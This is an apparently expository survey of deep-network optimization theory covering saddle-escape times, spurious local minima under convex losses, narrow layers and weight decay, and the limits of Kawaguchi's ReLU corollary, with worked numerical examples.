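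They proved the first step of the conjecture. Their theorem draws the weights from a Gaussian distribution and multiplies them all by a number α. As α shrinks toward zero, the time the flow takes to leave the origin grows without limit, and its path out approaches that of a network with hidden width one, in which every matrix has rank one. This happens with probability one for networks of up to three matrices. For deeper networks they proved only a probability of at least one half, because they could not rule out the flow getting stuck at the origin or at saddles connected to it. The theorem also assumes that, at the origin, the gradient of the loss with respect to the end-to-end matrix has a unique largest singular value.

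Stopping on a plateau is not always harmful, because the network's end-to-end matrix is then close to the best one of its rank, and a simpler fit may do better on new data. Achour and colleagues describe this as short-term implicit regularization, a preference for simple solutions that comes from the training method rather than from a term in the loss.

### Nonlinear networks with small weights

Some nonlinear networks have similar waiting times. Near zero, a smooth activation function such as tanh is almost linear, so a network with small enough weights at first behaves much like a linear one. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) used this to calculate how long such a network with a single output takes to leave the neighborhood of the saddle.

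They start the first r layers at a small scale ε and the remaining layers at a scale of about one. Under gradient flow on squared loss, the escape time is proportional to

- 1/Γ for r = 1,
- log(1/ε)/Γ for r = 2,
- ε^{−(r−2)}/Γ for r ≥ 3.

Here Γ measures the linear correlation between the input x and the target y. It is the length of the vector obtained by averaging yx over the data. The waiting time of a ten-layer network is proportional to 1/ε if three of its layers are small, and to 1/ε⁸ if all ten are. Total depth, width and activation function affect only the constant factor.

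The proof needs the small layers to grow together, as the equal scalar weights do. In a linear network, gradient flow guarantees this by keeping the difference between the squared norms of neighboring matrices constant. With an activation function σ, the difference changes at a rate that depends on

zσ′(z) − σ(z),

where z is the input to the activation function. This is zero if σ is linear. For tanh it is about −⅔z³, or −0.0007 when z = 0.1. Rawal and DeWeese showed that the resulting drift stays negligible until the network escapes.

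They tested the formula in simulations with one to six small layers. For each r, they set the constant factor using the smallest value of ε and predicted the escape times for the other values. The predictions closely matched the measurements. The theory does not apply if Γ is zero, because there is then no linear signal to move the network away from the saddle.

The rectifier requires a different argument because its sharp corner at zero rules out a linear approximation there. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, used the fact that multiplying all the weights by a positive number λ multiplies the network's output by λ^N. Close to the origin, the change in the loss scales the same way. If the weights start in a direction along which gradient flow moves straight outward, their norm grows like the scalar weights. The time spent near the saddle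 is again logarithmic for two layers and follows the power N − 2 for deeper networks.

Bantzis and colleagues also showed that, in the fastest of these escape directions, the largest singular value of layer ℓ's weight matrix exceeds the others by a factor that grows at least as fast as ℓ^{1/4}, so the later layers are close to rank one. The first few layers can have a higher rank, unlike in the first escape of a linear network. As with linear networks, the theorem covers only the first saddle, and the sequence of later saddles is a conjecture.

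### Starting points that avoid the delay

Larger starting weights can avoid the long wait near a saddle. Jacot and colleagues considered networks of hidden width n whose weights start with variance n^{−γ}. If γ is greater than 1, the distance from the starting point to the nearest saddle shrinks to zero as the width grows, while the distance to the nearest global minimum stays roughly constant. If γ is less than 1, the starting point is very close to a global minimum and far from every saddle, though they require γ to be at least 1 − 1/N to keep the end-to-end matrix from becoming too large. In their experiments with four matrices, the plateaus grew longer with width when γ was greater than 1. When γ was less than 1, the loss of the wide networks fell at the steady exponential rate predicted by theory.

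Three theorems guarantee fast convergence from particular kinds of starting point. Sanjeev Arora and co-authors proved in 2019 that gradient descent on a deep linear network reduces the excess loss by at least a constant factor per step under these conditions:

- The inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
- No hidden layer is narrower than the smaller of the input and output layers.
- The weights are approximately balanced.
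- The initial loss is lower than that of any end-to-end matrix without full rank.

The last condition keeps training away from saddles. Networks this wide have no saddle at which the end-to-end matrix W has full rank, so under this condition every saddle has a higher loss than the starting point. With a suitable step size the loss never increases, so training cannot reach a saddle. Balance alone would not guarantee this, because balanced saddles can be non-strict in deeper networks.

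Balance is useful because it spreads W evenly over the factors, so that none of them becomes too small. If the matrices are square and exactly balanced, the gradient with respect to each one has norm at least

σ^{(N−1)/N} ‖G‖,

where σ is the smallest singular value of W. In the example with Y = diag(3, 1), suppose that three balanced matrices start with the product diag(3, 0.5). The loss is 0.125, and since it cannot rise, W stays within distance 0.5 of Y and σ stays at or above 0.5. Under gradient flow, the loss then falls by at least half every 0.3 time units.

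The condition on the initial loss is hard to meet. In this example the best matrix of rank one has loss 0.5, so W must start within distance 1 of the solution. Very small initial weights give a loss near 5, which is too high. Shamir points out that standard random initialization does not generally meet the conditions.

Simon Du and Wei Hu's 2019 theorem covers Xavier initialization, but it requires wide layers. The width must be at least proportional to the depth and must also grow with quantities that depend on the data, the number of outputs and the desired probability of success. Gradient descent then very probably reaches a global minimum in a polynomial number of steps. Shamir's networks of width 25 were presumably too narrow for this guarantee.

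Because C = W_N⋯W_2 has full rank, such networks stay away from strict saddles as well as non-strict ones. As Achour and colleagues note, Du and Hu prove that the smallest singular value of C stays above a positive bound at every step. The gradient with respect to W_1 is CᵀG, whose norm is at least that singular value times ‖G‖. This gradient can therefore be zero only if G = 0, which means the network is at a global minimum.

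In 2020 Wei Hu, Lechao Xiao and Jeffrey Pennington proved that orthogonal initialization removes the need for width to grow with depth. Each weight matrix starts as a scaled orthogonal matrix, which changes the lengths of all vectors by the same factor. A product of any number of such square matrices does the same, but a product of random Gaussian matrices stretches some directions far more than others as depth increases. They showed that, in sufficiently wide networks, the products stay close enough to their starting values during training that the gradient cannot vanish before the error does.

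The width requirement matters even with orthogonal initialization. At width one, an unscaled orthogonal matrix is 1 or −1, so all the weights start with equal magnitudes. If the product of the weights has the opposite sign to the target, which happens half the time when the signs are random, gradient descent with small steps converges to the saddle at the origin.

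## Other losses, narrow layers and weight decay

Kawaguchi's theorem is about squared loss with no penalty on the weights. Classifiers usually minimize cross-entropy loss, and many training runs add weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Under any differentiable convex loss, a linear network still has no spurious local minima if its hidden layers are wide enough, but it can have them if a hidden layer is narrow. In a network with three or more weight matrices, even slight weight decay creates a spurious local minimum where all the weights are zero.

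### Any differentiable convex loss

Let the loss be f(W), where W is the end-to-end matrix and f is any differentiable function, and let G be the gradient of f at W. For squared loss, G is (WX − Y)Xᵀ, as before. In *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, Thomas Laurent and James von Brecht proved that G = 0 at every local minimum of the deep network if no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output. If f is convex, G = 0 means that W is a global minimum.

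The theorem makes no assumptions about the data and covers cross-entropy loss. A linear classifier meets the width condition if every hidden layer has at least as many units as there are classes. Some convex losses have no minimum, such as log(1 + e^(−w)), which keeps falling as w grows. For these losses, G is never zero, so the deep network has no local minima.

The proof resembles the last case of Kawaguchi's. Suppose that the input is no wider than the output (otherwise, transpose everything). The gradient with respect to the last matrix gives

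G(W_{N−1}⋯W_1)ᵀ = 0.

If W_{N−1}⋯W_1 sends no nonzero vector to zero, then G = 0. Otherwise, let W_k be the first matrix for which the product W_k⋯W_1 sends some nonzero vector to zero. Every hidden layer from the kth onward then has a direction that no input can reach, because the layer is at least as wide as the input. Changing how the next matrix acts on that direction does not change W.

Small changes of this sort therefore lead to other local minima with the same W and the same G. At all of them, the gradient with respect to W_k is zero, which implies

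(W_N⋯W_{k+1})ᵀG = 0.

Laurent and von Brecht compare two of these minima that differ only in W_{k+1}, which shows that the equation still holds without W_{k+1}. They then remove W_{k+2} in the same way, and so on, until only G = 0 is left.

They also showed that the loss has to be differentiable. Their counterexample has one input, one hidden unit and two outputs, x and y, with the convex loss

f(x, y) = |x| + max(1 − y, 0) − 1.

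The minimum value is −1, at x = 0 and y ≥ 1. Now set W_1 = 0 and W_2 = (1, 0), which gives x = y = 0 and a loss of 0. Lowering the loss requires increasing y, but after a small change W_2 still points almost entirely along x, so changing W_1 changes x much more than y. With W_1 = 0.1 and W_2 = (1, 0.2), the loss rises to 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.08. The starting point is a spurious local minimum. If x² replaces |x|, the same change lowers the loss to 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01, and the starting point is no longer a local minimum.

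The convexity of the loss also matters. For the nonconvex f(x, y) = x² − y², the same weights are a local minimum of the network's loss, although x = y = 0 is a saddle of f.

The theorem does not rule out non-strict saddles. With three or more matrices and any twice-differentiable f, the Hessian at the all-zero point is still zero.

### Narrow layers

In *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019) explained why narrow layers make the choice of loss important. They proved that, for any smooth convex f, the end-to-end matrix W at a spurious local minimum must have rank p, the highest rank the bottleneck allows. If W has lower rank at a critical point and G is not zero, there is another factorization of W arbitrarily close by where the gradient with respect to the weights is nonzero, so the critical point is a saddle. The network therefore has spurious local minima exactly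 when f has them on the set of matrices of rank at most p.

If the hidden layers are wide enough, the set of matrices the network can represent contains every matrix of the right shape. A convex function on it has no spurious local minima, which gives Laurent and von Brecht's result again. A bottleneck makes the set non-convex. For example, diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) both have rank one, but their midpoint has rank two. A convex function can have several separate minima on such a set.

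Networks with a single output avoid this problem because every nonzero row vector has rank one. Trager and colleagues showed that, under any smooth convex loss, every critical point of such a network either is a global minimum or has W = 0.

For squared loss, the bottleneck creates no bad local minima because of the loss's geometry. If XXᵀ is invertible, a change of coordinates turns the loss into the squared distance between W and a fixed matrix Q, plus a constant. If the singular values of Q are distinct and positive, the number of independent descent directions at a critical point of rank p equals the number of pairs in which an omitted singular value is larger than a kept one. Only the critical point that keeps the p largest singular values has no descent directions.

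Trager and colleagues compare this to measuring the distance from a fixed point to a circle. Unless the fixed point is the center, the distance has only two critical points on the circle, the nearest point and the farthest point. On an ellipse, the distance from a fixed point near the center has two local minima, close to the ends of the short axis. For matrices of limited rank, ordinary squared distance behaves like the distance to a circle, and most other quadratic losses behave like the distance to an ellipse.

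### A spurious minimum from unequal weights on the errors

The two-by-two example with Y = diag(3, 1) and hidden width one shows how this can happen. Suppose that the loss counts the off-diagonal errors K times:

f(W) = ½(w₁₁ − 3)² + ½(w₂₂ − 1)² + (K/2)(w₁₂² + w₂₁²).

This is smooth and convex, and K = 1 gives the usual squared loss. Near diag(0, 1), a rank-one matrix with w₂₂ = 1 has off-diagonal entries a and b and upper left entry ab. Its loss is, to second order,

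4.5 − 3ab + (K/2)(a² + b²).

For K = 1, setting a = b = ε gives 4.5 − 2ε², so diag(0, 1) is a saddle, as before. For K = 4, the same change gives 4.5 + ε². When K > 3, no small change lowers the loss, even if it also changes w₂₂, so diag(0, 1) is a spurious local minimum with loss 4.5, even though diag(3, 0) has loss 0.5. Rotating from one eigenvector to the other introduces off-diagonal errors, and K determines how much they add to the loss. A second hidden unit removes this obstacle because the network can then reach diag(ε², 1) without any off-diagonal error.

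In this example, the critical value of K is the ratio of the two singular values, 3/1. If they differed by only 1%, K = 1.02 would be enough. A slight change to the squared loss is harmless here when the singular values are well separated.

Trager and colleagues tested how often extra minima appear when the change is large. They took the three-by-three matrices of rank one, for which ordinary squared distance has three critical points and one minimum. In each of 2,000 trials they drew a random target and applied a random linear change of coordinates to the nine entries before measuring the distance. The number of local minima was:

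| Local minima | Trials |
|---|---|
| 1 | 597 |
| 2 | 1,005 |
| 3 | 365 |
| 4 | 33 |

About 70% of the trials had at least two local minima. These random losses are not typical of training, so the percentage does not indicate how often a network with a bottleneck and cross-entropy loss has spurious minima. But the trials show that convexity and smoothness are not enough to exclude them. Finding the best matrix of limited rank becomes NP-hard in general when the errors have unequal weights.

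### How weight decay changes the origin

For three scalar weights, weight decay gives the loss

L = ½(1 − w₁w₂w₃)² + (c/2)(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²),

where c > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Near the origin, formerly a non-strict saddle, the fit to the data improves only at third order, but the penalty rises at second order, which matters more for small weights. The Hessian at the origin is c times the identity matrix, so for every c > 0 the origin is a local minimum, with loss ½.

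At (1, 1, 1) the loss is 3c/2. If c is less than 1/3, this is below the loss of ½ at the origin, so the local minimum there is spurious. Slightly smaller weights give a lower loss than (1, 1, 1), and they extend the range to all positive c below about 0.397.

At any other critical point, cw_i² = P(1 − P) for all three weights, where P is their product. They therefore have the same magnitude, w, which satisfies

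w − w⁴ = c.

The left side has a maximum of about 0.472 at w ≈ 0.63. When c is below this maximum, there are two solutions. The smaller solution gives strict saddles and the larger gives local minima.

| Penalty c | Origin | Larger solution |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.397 | Spurious local minimum | Global minima |
| 0.397 to 0.472 | Global minimum | Spurious local minima |
| Above 0.472 | Global minimum | Does not exist |

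The outcome now depends on the starting point. With c = 0.1, the two solutions are about 0.100 and 0.964. Under gradient flow, three equal weights that start above 0.100 converge to 0.964, where the loss is about 0.145. If they start below 0.100, they converge to zero, where the loss is ½. Without weight decay, they would have moved away from the origin, however slowly.

Depth makes this worse. For N equal weights and a small penalty c, weights that start below about c^{1/(N−2)} shrink to zero. With five weights, a penalty of only c = 0.001 pulls weights that start at 0.09 to zero.

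Two weights behave differently because the fit to the data and the penalty both act at second order. At the origin, the loss

½(1 − vw)² + (c/2)(v² + w²)

has Hessian eigenvalues c − 1 and c + 1. The origin is therefore a strict saddle for c below 1. For c of 1 or more, it is the global minimum.

The argument for three weights extends to three or more matrices, where the Hessian at the all-zero point is c times the identity for any data and widths. The argument also applies to ReLU networks without bias terms, since their output shrinks at least as fast as the product of the norms of the weight matrices.

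### Every critical point under weight decay

Chen, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, classified all the critical points of

‖W_N⋯W_1 − Y‖² + λ_1‖W_1‖² + … + λ_N‖W_N‖²,

where every λ_j is positive. If every λ_j equals c, half of this expression is the loss in the examples here. It corresponds to training on uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. Chen and colleagues make no assumption about the widths, except that at least one layer has width two or more, and they allow Y to have repeated singular values.

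Combining the gradient equations for neighboring matrices shows that, at every critical point,

λ_{j+1}W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} = λ_jW_jW_jᵀ.

With equal penalties, the weights are therefore balanced. Each singular value y that the network has learned then behaves like a separate chain of scalar weights, whose common magnitude w satisfies

w^{N−2}(y − w^N) = c.

As in the scalar case, this equation has a smaller and a larger solution if c is low enough. For three or more matrices, Chen and colleagues proved that a critical point is

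- a strict saddle if the network has missed a singular value larger than one it has learned, or if any learned singular value uses the smaller solution;
- a local minimum if the network has learned the largest singular values and all of them use the larger solution;
- a non-strict saddle if the network has learned the largest singular values and, for at least one of them, the two solutions coincide.

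A local minimum is global only if the objective would not decrease when the network drops a singular value it has learned or adds one it could learn but has not.

The solutions coincide only at exact values of the penalties. Non-strict saddles are therefore absent if and only if

λ_1λ_2⋯λ_N ≠ ((N − 2)/N)^{N−2} (N/(2N − 2))^{2N−2} y_i^{2N−2}

for each of the largest singular values y_i of Y, up to the highest rank the network allows. (This is a simplified form of the condition in the paper.) For three matrices, the right side is 27y_i⁴/256. With equal penalties and y_i = 1, it excludes only c ≈ 0.472.

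For three two-by-two matrices, Y = diag(3, 1) and c = 0.1, there are three kinds of local minimum, in which the network has learned nothing, only the singular value 3, or both singular values. Their losses, including the penalty, are 5, about 0.81 and about 0.45, so the first two kinds are spurious. These two correspond to the plateaus at losses 5 and 0.5 in training without weight decay. The penalty turns the non-strict saddles at those plateaus into local minima by adding upward curvature in their flat directions.

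Chen and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, for a network of only two matrices, every critical point is still either a global minimum or a strict saddle under weight decay.

### Uniqueness and sharpness

Without weight decay, global minima with the same end-to-end matrix can differ greatly in how sharply the loss curves around them. For three scalar weights, (1, 1, 1) and (10, 1, 0.1) are both global minima, but the largest Hessian eigenvalue is 3 at the first and about 101 at the second. Gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if its step size is below 2 divided by this eigenvalue, so the step size must be below about 0.67 for the first and 0.02 for the second.

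Kamber and Parhi (2026) showed in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* that weight decay removes this variation for scalar weights. Unless the penalty is exactly at a threshold, all global minima have the same product and the same Hessian eigenvalues. With c = 0.1, the four global minima differ only in the signs of their weights, and all have eigenvalues of about 2.49, 0.2 and 0.2.

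For matrices, Kamber and Parhi assume that no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output. The cheapest way to produce an end-to-end matrix with singular values s_i is to give every layer the singular values s_i^{1/N}. Each s_i then contributes separately to the loss, and the network chooses it to minimize

½(y_i − s_i)² + (Nc/2)s_i^{2/N}.

With two matrices, the penalty is cs_i, so as c increases, the best s_i falls steadily as y_i − c until it reaches zero, and then stays there. With three or more, the penalty rises infinitely steeply from s_i = 0, so zero is always a local minimum and the best s_i jumps to it as c increases. For three matrices and y_i = 1, the best s_i drops from 0.5 to 0 as c passes 0.397.

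Each singular value of Y has its own threshold for c. For three matrices and Y = diag(3, 1), the network at a global minimum has learned both singular values if c is below about 0.397, only the 3 if c is between 0.397 and 1.72, and neither if c is above 1.72. Kamber and Parhi proved that the best end-to-end matrix is unique unless c exactly equals the threshold of some singular value of Y. When that matrix is unique, the norm of each layer is also the same at every global minimum.

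They proved only a lower bound on the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues for matrices, but Chen and colleagues' classification implies that all global minima are equally sharp when the best end-to-end matrix is unique. In that case, any two global minima differ only by rotations or reflections that leave both the loss and the Hessian's eigenvalues unchanged.

The global minimum can be hard to find even when it is unique. When Kamber and Parhi trained networks with three and four matrices to illustrate the collapse to zero, they had to search exhaustively for suitable training settings at each level of weight decay.

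### Convergence with weight decay

With weight decay, every saddle is strict for all but finitely many values of c, so the theorems on random starting points apply to all the saddles. The weights also stay bounded, because the penalty cannot exceed the initial loss if the loss does not increase. Gradient flow therefore converges to a local minimum from almost every starting point, but that minimum may be spurious, and it may be the point where all the weights are zero.

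Chen, Jiang and Wang (2026), in *Error Bound Analysis for the Regularized Loss of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, analyzed the speed of convergence. They assume that no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output, and that the penalties avoid the same exceptional values. For two matrices, λ_1λ_2 must not equal the square of any positive singular value of Y. They proved that, near the set of critical points,

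distance to the set ≤ κ × (norm of the gradient)

for some constant κ. The gradient therefore cannot become very small while the weights are still relatively far from a critical point. Once gradient descent with a suitable step size gets close enough to the critical point it converges to, its error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step.

The exceptional values matter. For example, with two scalar weights and c = 1, each component of the gradient is x³ when both weights equal x, so no constant κ works near the origin. Under gradient flow, x shrinks only like 1/√(2t), rather than exponentially.

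The error bound applies to global minima, spurious minima and saddles alike, so it does not show that the final fit is good. *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Laus, Parkinson and colleagues, 2025) proved that the fit is good for wide networks with a standard random initialization. These networks learn to reconstruct a signal with d components from m < d linear measurements. The signals all lie in an unknown low-dimensional subspace, and the measurements approximately preserve their lengths. The inputs may not span the input space, in which case many end-to-end matrices fit the training data perfectly.

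The theorem sets the weight decay in proportion to an accuracy parameter γ between 0 and 1. The hidden width must be at least proportional to d, with a factor that depends on the depth and the data. With high probability, training then has two phases:

1. The reconstruction error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step until it is roughly proportional to γ.
2. The error stays at that level, up to a constant factor, while weight decay shrinks the network's response to inputs outside the span of the training measurements.

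The second phase makes the network less sensitive to noise. Laus and colleagues saw this effect in a linear network with five matrices and hidden width 400, trained on 200-component signals from a five-dimensional subspace. The network reconstructed signals from noisy measurements more accurately with weight decay than without it.

The local minimum at zero still exists in these networks, but a wide network's random initial weights are far from it, and the network fits the data before weight decay has shrunk the weights much. The guarantee covers a number of steps proportional to 1/γ, so reaching a tenth of the error takes about ten times as many steps. It does not cover later steps or show that the weights converge to a global minimum.

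## From linear to nonlinear networks

Kawaguchi also extended the 2016 theorem to networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). The extension averages over whether each ReLU is active, and the averaged network is linear. Without the averaging, the theorem is false, because even a slight nonlinearity in the activation function creates spurious local minima for almost every dataset. The positive results for nonlinear networks are weaker, and most require many hidden units.

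### Averaging over the rectifiers

A rectifier either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. One can therefore write each output of a ReLU network as a sum over paths, where a path runs from one input through one unit in each hidden layer to the output. Each path contributes

(input) × Z × (product of the N weights along the path),

where the gate Z is 1 if every rectifier on the path is active and 0 otherwise. A network with three hidden layers of 100 units has a million paths from each input to each output.

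Kawaguchi's Corollary 3.2 then takes three steps:

1. Assume that each gate is random and equals 1 with the same probability ρ.
2. Assume that the gates are independent of the inputs and the weights.
3. Average the output over the gates and multiply it by 1/ρ.

Averaging replaces each gate with ρ, which the factor 1/ρ cancels. The remaining sum of inputs times weights is the output of the linear network W_N⋯W_1X, so all four parts of the theorem also hold for the averaged network.

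In an actual network, the inputs and weights determine the gates, and this dependence makes the network nonlinear. For example, a network could have one input x and two hidden units with incoming weights 1 and −1 and output weights 1. One unit is active when x is positive and the other when x is negative, so the network computes |x|. If each gate were open half the time regardless of x, the rescaled average output would be x − x = 0.

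The corollary is also limited to the loss of the average output, not the average loss. The NeurIPS abstract describes Kawaguchi's result as being about an "expected loss function", but the proof averages the output before squaring the error. Suppose a network has a single path with weight product P, input 1, target 1 and ρ = ½, so its rescaled output is 2P or 0 with equal probability. The loss of the average output is ½(P − 1)², which is lowest at P = 1, whereas the average loss is ½(P − 1)² + ½P², which is lowest at P = ½.

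### Seven assumptions and a spin glass

Both assumptions come from Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2015), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, an attempt to derive the random-function picture of the loss surface from a ReLU network. They began with the same sum over paths but needed seven assumptions. Later that year, Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015), in *Open Problem*, asked whether theorists could drop some of them. Kawaguchi kept weaker versions of two:

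| Label | Assumption | Kept by Kawaguchi |
|---|---|---|
| A1p | Every path is open with the same probability | Yes |
| A2p | The inputs have a normal distribution | No |
| A3p | Most weights are redundant, so a network with few distinct weights predicts almost as well | No |
| A4p | The distinct weights are spread evenly over the connections | No |
| A5u | Whether a path is open does not depend on the inputs or weights | Yes |
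| A6u | Different paths have independent inputs, even if they start at the same input unit | No |
| A7p | The squares of the weights have a fixed sum | No |

With all seven assumptions, the loss becomes the energy of a spherical spin glass, a model that physicists use for magnets with irregularly aligned spins. Apart from constants, it is

Λ^{−(N−1)/2} Σ X_{i₁…i_N} w_{i₁}⋯w_{i_N},

where the coefficients X are independent normal random numbers, w_1, …, w_Λ are the distinct weights, and their squares add up to Λ. The number of paths is Λ^N.

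Mathematicians had already worked out where the critical points of this function lie when Λ is large. With overwhelming probability, every critical point whose energy is above −ΛE_∞, where

E_∞ = 2√((N − 1)/N),

is a saddle with many downward directions. The local minima, and the saddles with only a few downward directions, lie in a band between this level and the global minimum. The band has layers. The lowest contains only local minima, the next also contains saddles with one downward direction, and so on. Choromanska and colleagues concluded that gradient descent on a large network should end in this band, at a local minimum almost as good as the global one. They also reported experiments in which the final losses of larger networks varied less.

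The spin-glass loss has exponentially many spurious local minima, and reaching the global minimum from one of them requires climbing a barrier whose height grows in proportion to Λ. Kawaguchi's corollary, by contrast, says that there are no spurious local minima. The conclusions can differ because the additional assumptions of the spin-glass model change the loss function. As Kawaguchi pointed out, the spin-glass loss no longer contains the targets Y, so its values are the same whatever the network is supposed to learn.

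### The reviewer's objection

A NeurIPS reviewer of Kawaguchi's paper called it misleading to announce a result on nonlinear networks but "pick a set of assumptions that makes the network linear". The reviewer noted that the nonlinear and linear losses are exactly equal, that readers could learn this only from the appendix, and that the paper would be better without the section on nonlinear networks. Two other reviewers called the independence assumption, A5u, unrealistic or said that theorists still had to remove it. The published abstract nevertheless puts the nonlinear result first.

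The reviewer was right about the mathematics. The corollary only supplements the theorem on linear networks with a set of conditions under which a ReLU network would become linear. Kawaguchi acknowledged "a gap between theory and practice" and wrote that future work would have to discard the two remaining assumptions. The more careful claim in the paper's conclusion is that bad local minima in a deep nonlinear network can arise only because of the activation functions. Later work showed that such minima do arise easily.

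### A slight bend is enough

Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small Nonlinearities in Activation Functions Create Bad Local Minima in Neural Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer, biases in both layers, and squared loss. Their activation function multiplies positive numbers by one slope and negative numbers by another. They proved that such a network has infinitely many spurious local minima if it has one output and at least two hidden units, the training inputs are all different, and no linear function fits the data exactly, which is true of almost all real datasets. The result holds even when the slopes are 1 + ε and 1, for any ε > 0.

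Three training examples, with inputs −1, 0 and 1 and targets 0, 0 and 1, are enough to illustrate the construction. Linear regression predicts −1/6, 1/3 and 5/6, with a loss of 1/12.

The first step is to find a local minimum with this loss. Suppose the hidden units have biases large enough to make their inputs positive on all three examples, and the other weights make the output the regression line. After any small change to the weights, the hidden units' inputs are still positive, so the output is still a straight line. No straight line has a loss below 1/12, so the point is a local minimum.

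The second step is to find weights with a lower loss. Here, a network with two hidden units can fit the data perfectly. Give the units incoming weights 1 and −1, no biases, and output weights

(1 + ε)/(2ε + ε²) and 1/(2ε + ε²).

The output is then 0 for x = −1 and x = 0, and 1 for x = 1. The output weights are about 50.2 and 49.8 when ε = 0.01.

If ε is zero, the network is linear and the point from the first step is a global minimum. For any positive ε, however small, the lowest possible loss is 0 and the same point is a spurious local minimum. The nonlinearity makes a much better fit possible elsewhere, because large weights can magnify the slight bend, but it does not raise the loss at the old minimum.

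For general data, Yun and colleagues sort the examples by their regression predictions and look for a place to split them so that the errors on each side do not add up to zero. Two hidden units facing in opposite directions can then raise all the predictions on one side of the split and lower all those on the other side by a small amount t. In the example, raising the prediction for x = −1 and lowering the other two gives the loss

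1/12 − t/3 + 3t²/2,

which is below 1/12 for small positive t. Some rarer datasets have no such split and need a longer proof.

Yun and colleagues also gave a single dataset for which smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid cause the same problem. The dataset has inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) with targets 0, 0 and 1. A network with two hidden units can fit these targets exactly, but its loss also has a local minimum where the network outputs 1/3 for every example.

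Gradient descent may rarely encounter the minima in the main theorem, whose construction requires every hidden unit to be active on every example. If the initial weights and biases have symmetric random distributions, each unit meets this condition with probability at most one half, so 100 units all meet it with probability at most about 10⁻³⁰. Training could still activate them all later, and the theorem does not cover the path training takes.

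### Fitting the output of another network

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, found local minima that gradient descent reaches. They trained a network, whose output is the sum of n rectifiers, to imitate a target network of the same kind with k rectifiers. The inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the target's weight vectors are perpendicular unit vectors, and the loss is averaged over that distribution rather than a finite sample. If n is at least k, a perfect fit exists.

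They proved that spurious local minima exist when n = k for every k from 6 to 20. The proof begins with an ordinary run of gradient descent that stops at a point with positive loss. Let g be an upper bound on the norm of the gradient there, λ the smallest Hessian eigenvalue and B a bound on the third derivatives. At distance t from the point, the loss is higher by at least

−gt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6.

If g is small enough and λ is positive, this expression is positive at some small distance. The loss on a sphere of that radius is then higher than at its center, so there is a local minimum inside. For six neurons, λ is about 0.0047 and the radius is about 10⁻⁷. The loss is at least 0.025, so the local minimum cannot be global. Safran and Shamir checked these bounds with software that controls rounding errors.

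At the minimum with six neurons, five of them each nearly match one target neuron and also contribute a little toward the remaining target. The sixth points partly away from that target.

To measure how often this happens, they ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starting points for each combination of sizes:

| Target neurons (k) | Runs ending at a spurious minimum, n = k | With one extra neuron, n = k + 1 |
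|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | None found |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |
| 20 | 94% | Not tested |

They found no spurious minima in networks of up to 20 neurons when there were two or more extra neurons. But the failure rate with one extra neuron rises steeply with k, so two may not be enough for larger networks.

The networks at these spurious minima fit the target imperfectly, but much better than always predicting the average target would. Their average loss is 0.025 for six target neurons and 0.033 for twenty, compared with about 1.0 and 3.4 for the constant prediction.

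For networks with fewer than six neurons, Safran and Shamir's runs always seemed to reach a global minimum. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this happens with two neurons if the angle between the target's weight vectors is at most 90 degrees. It classifies every critical point at which both trained neurons have nonzero weights as either a global minimum or a strict saddle, and shows that gradient flow reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point.

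They also described the path from small initial weights. Both neurons first turn toward the direction halfway between the two targets and grow until they are close to a saddle, where they are identical. The neurons separate only after that, each moving toward one target. If the targets are perpendicular, the loss falls from about 0.66 to about 0.09 at this saddle, and then to zero. For suitable small random starts, the time needed to separate grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs, which is consistent with a strict saddle.

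### Every critical point of a cubic network

Ibragimov, Mukhammadiev and Salimova (2026), in *Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks*, gave a complete classification for the activation function x³. Their networks have one input, one hidden layer and one output, and the target is a straight line over an interval, such as x between −1 and 1. Each hidden unit contributes c(x + p)³, where c depends on the unit's weights and p, called the pivot, is its bias divided by its incoming weight.

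A perfect fit needs at least three different pivots, as in

(x + 1)³ + (x − 1)³ − 2x³ = 6x.

With fewer than three hidden units the loss can come arbitrarily close to zero, but only if the weights grow without limit.

The network also has local minima that are not global. At these points every pivot is 0, the output is 7x³/5, and exactly one coefficient c is positive and the rest are negative. The squared error, integrated over the interval, is about 0.11, compared with 0.67 for a network that always outputs zero.

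The signs matter because the output lacks a positive multiple of x. Changing the pivots from 0 to small values p_i adds approximately

3x² Σ c_i p_i + 3x Σ c_i p_i²

to the output. If c_1 and c_2 are both positive, setting p_1 = δ/c_1 and p_2 = −δ/c_2 cancels the x² term and leaves a positive multiple of x. The loss falls, so the point is a saddle. If only one coefficient is positive, any small pivots that cancel the x² term add a negative multiple of x.

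These local minima exist at every width, but they are less typical in wider networks. With ten hidden units, for example, only 10 of the 1,024 possible sign patterns have exactly one positive coefficient. As in the linear case, the loss has no local maxima.

### Starting points that rule out a global minimum

Ibragimov and colleagues cite several proofs that methods based on gradient descent can fail to converge to a global minimum. In ReLU networks, this can happen when a hidden unit is inactive on every training example. Its weights then have zero gradient, so neither stochastic gradient descent nor Adam ever changes them.

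Suppose the inputs are −1, 0 and 1, the targets are 1, 0 and 1, and the network has two ReLU units with biases. The network can fit the data exactly by computing |x|. A unit with incoming weight w and bias b is inactive on all three examples if b is less than −|w|. If one unit starts this way, the network's output can only be nondecreasing or nonincreasing in x, so the loss cannot fall below ¼.

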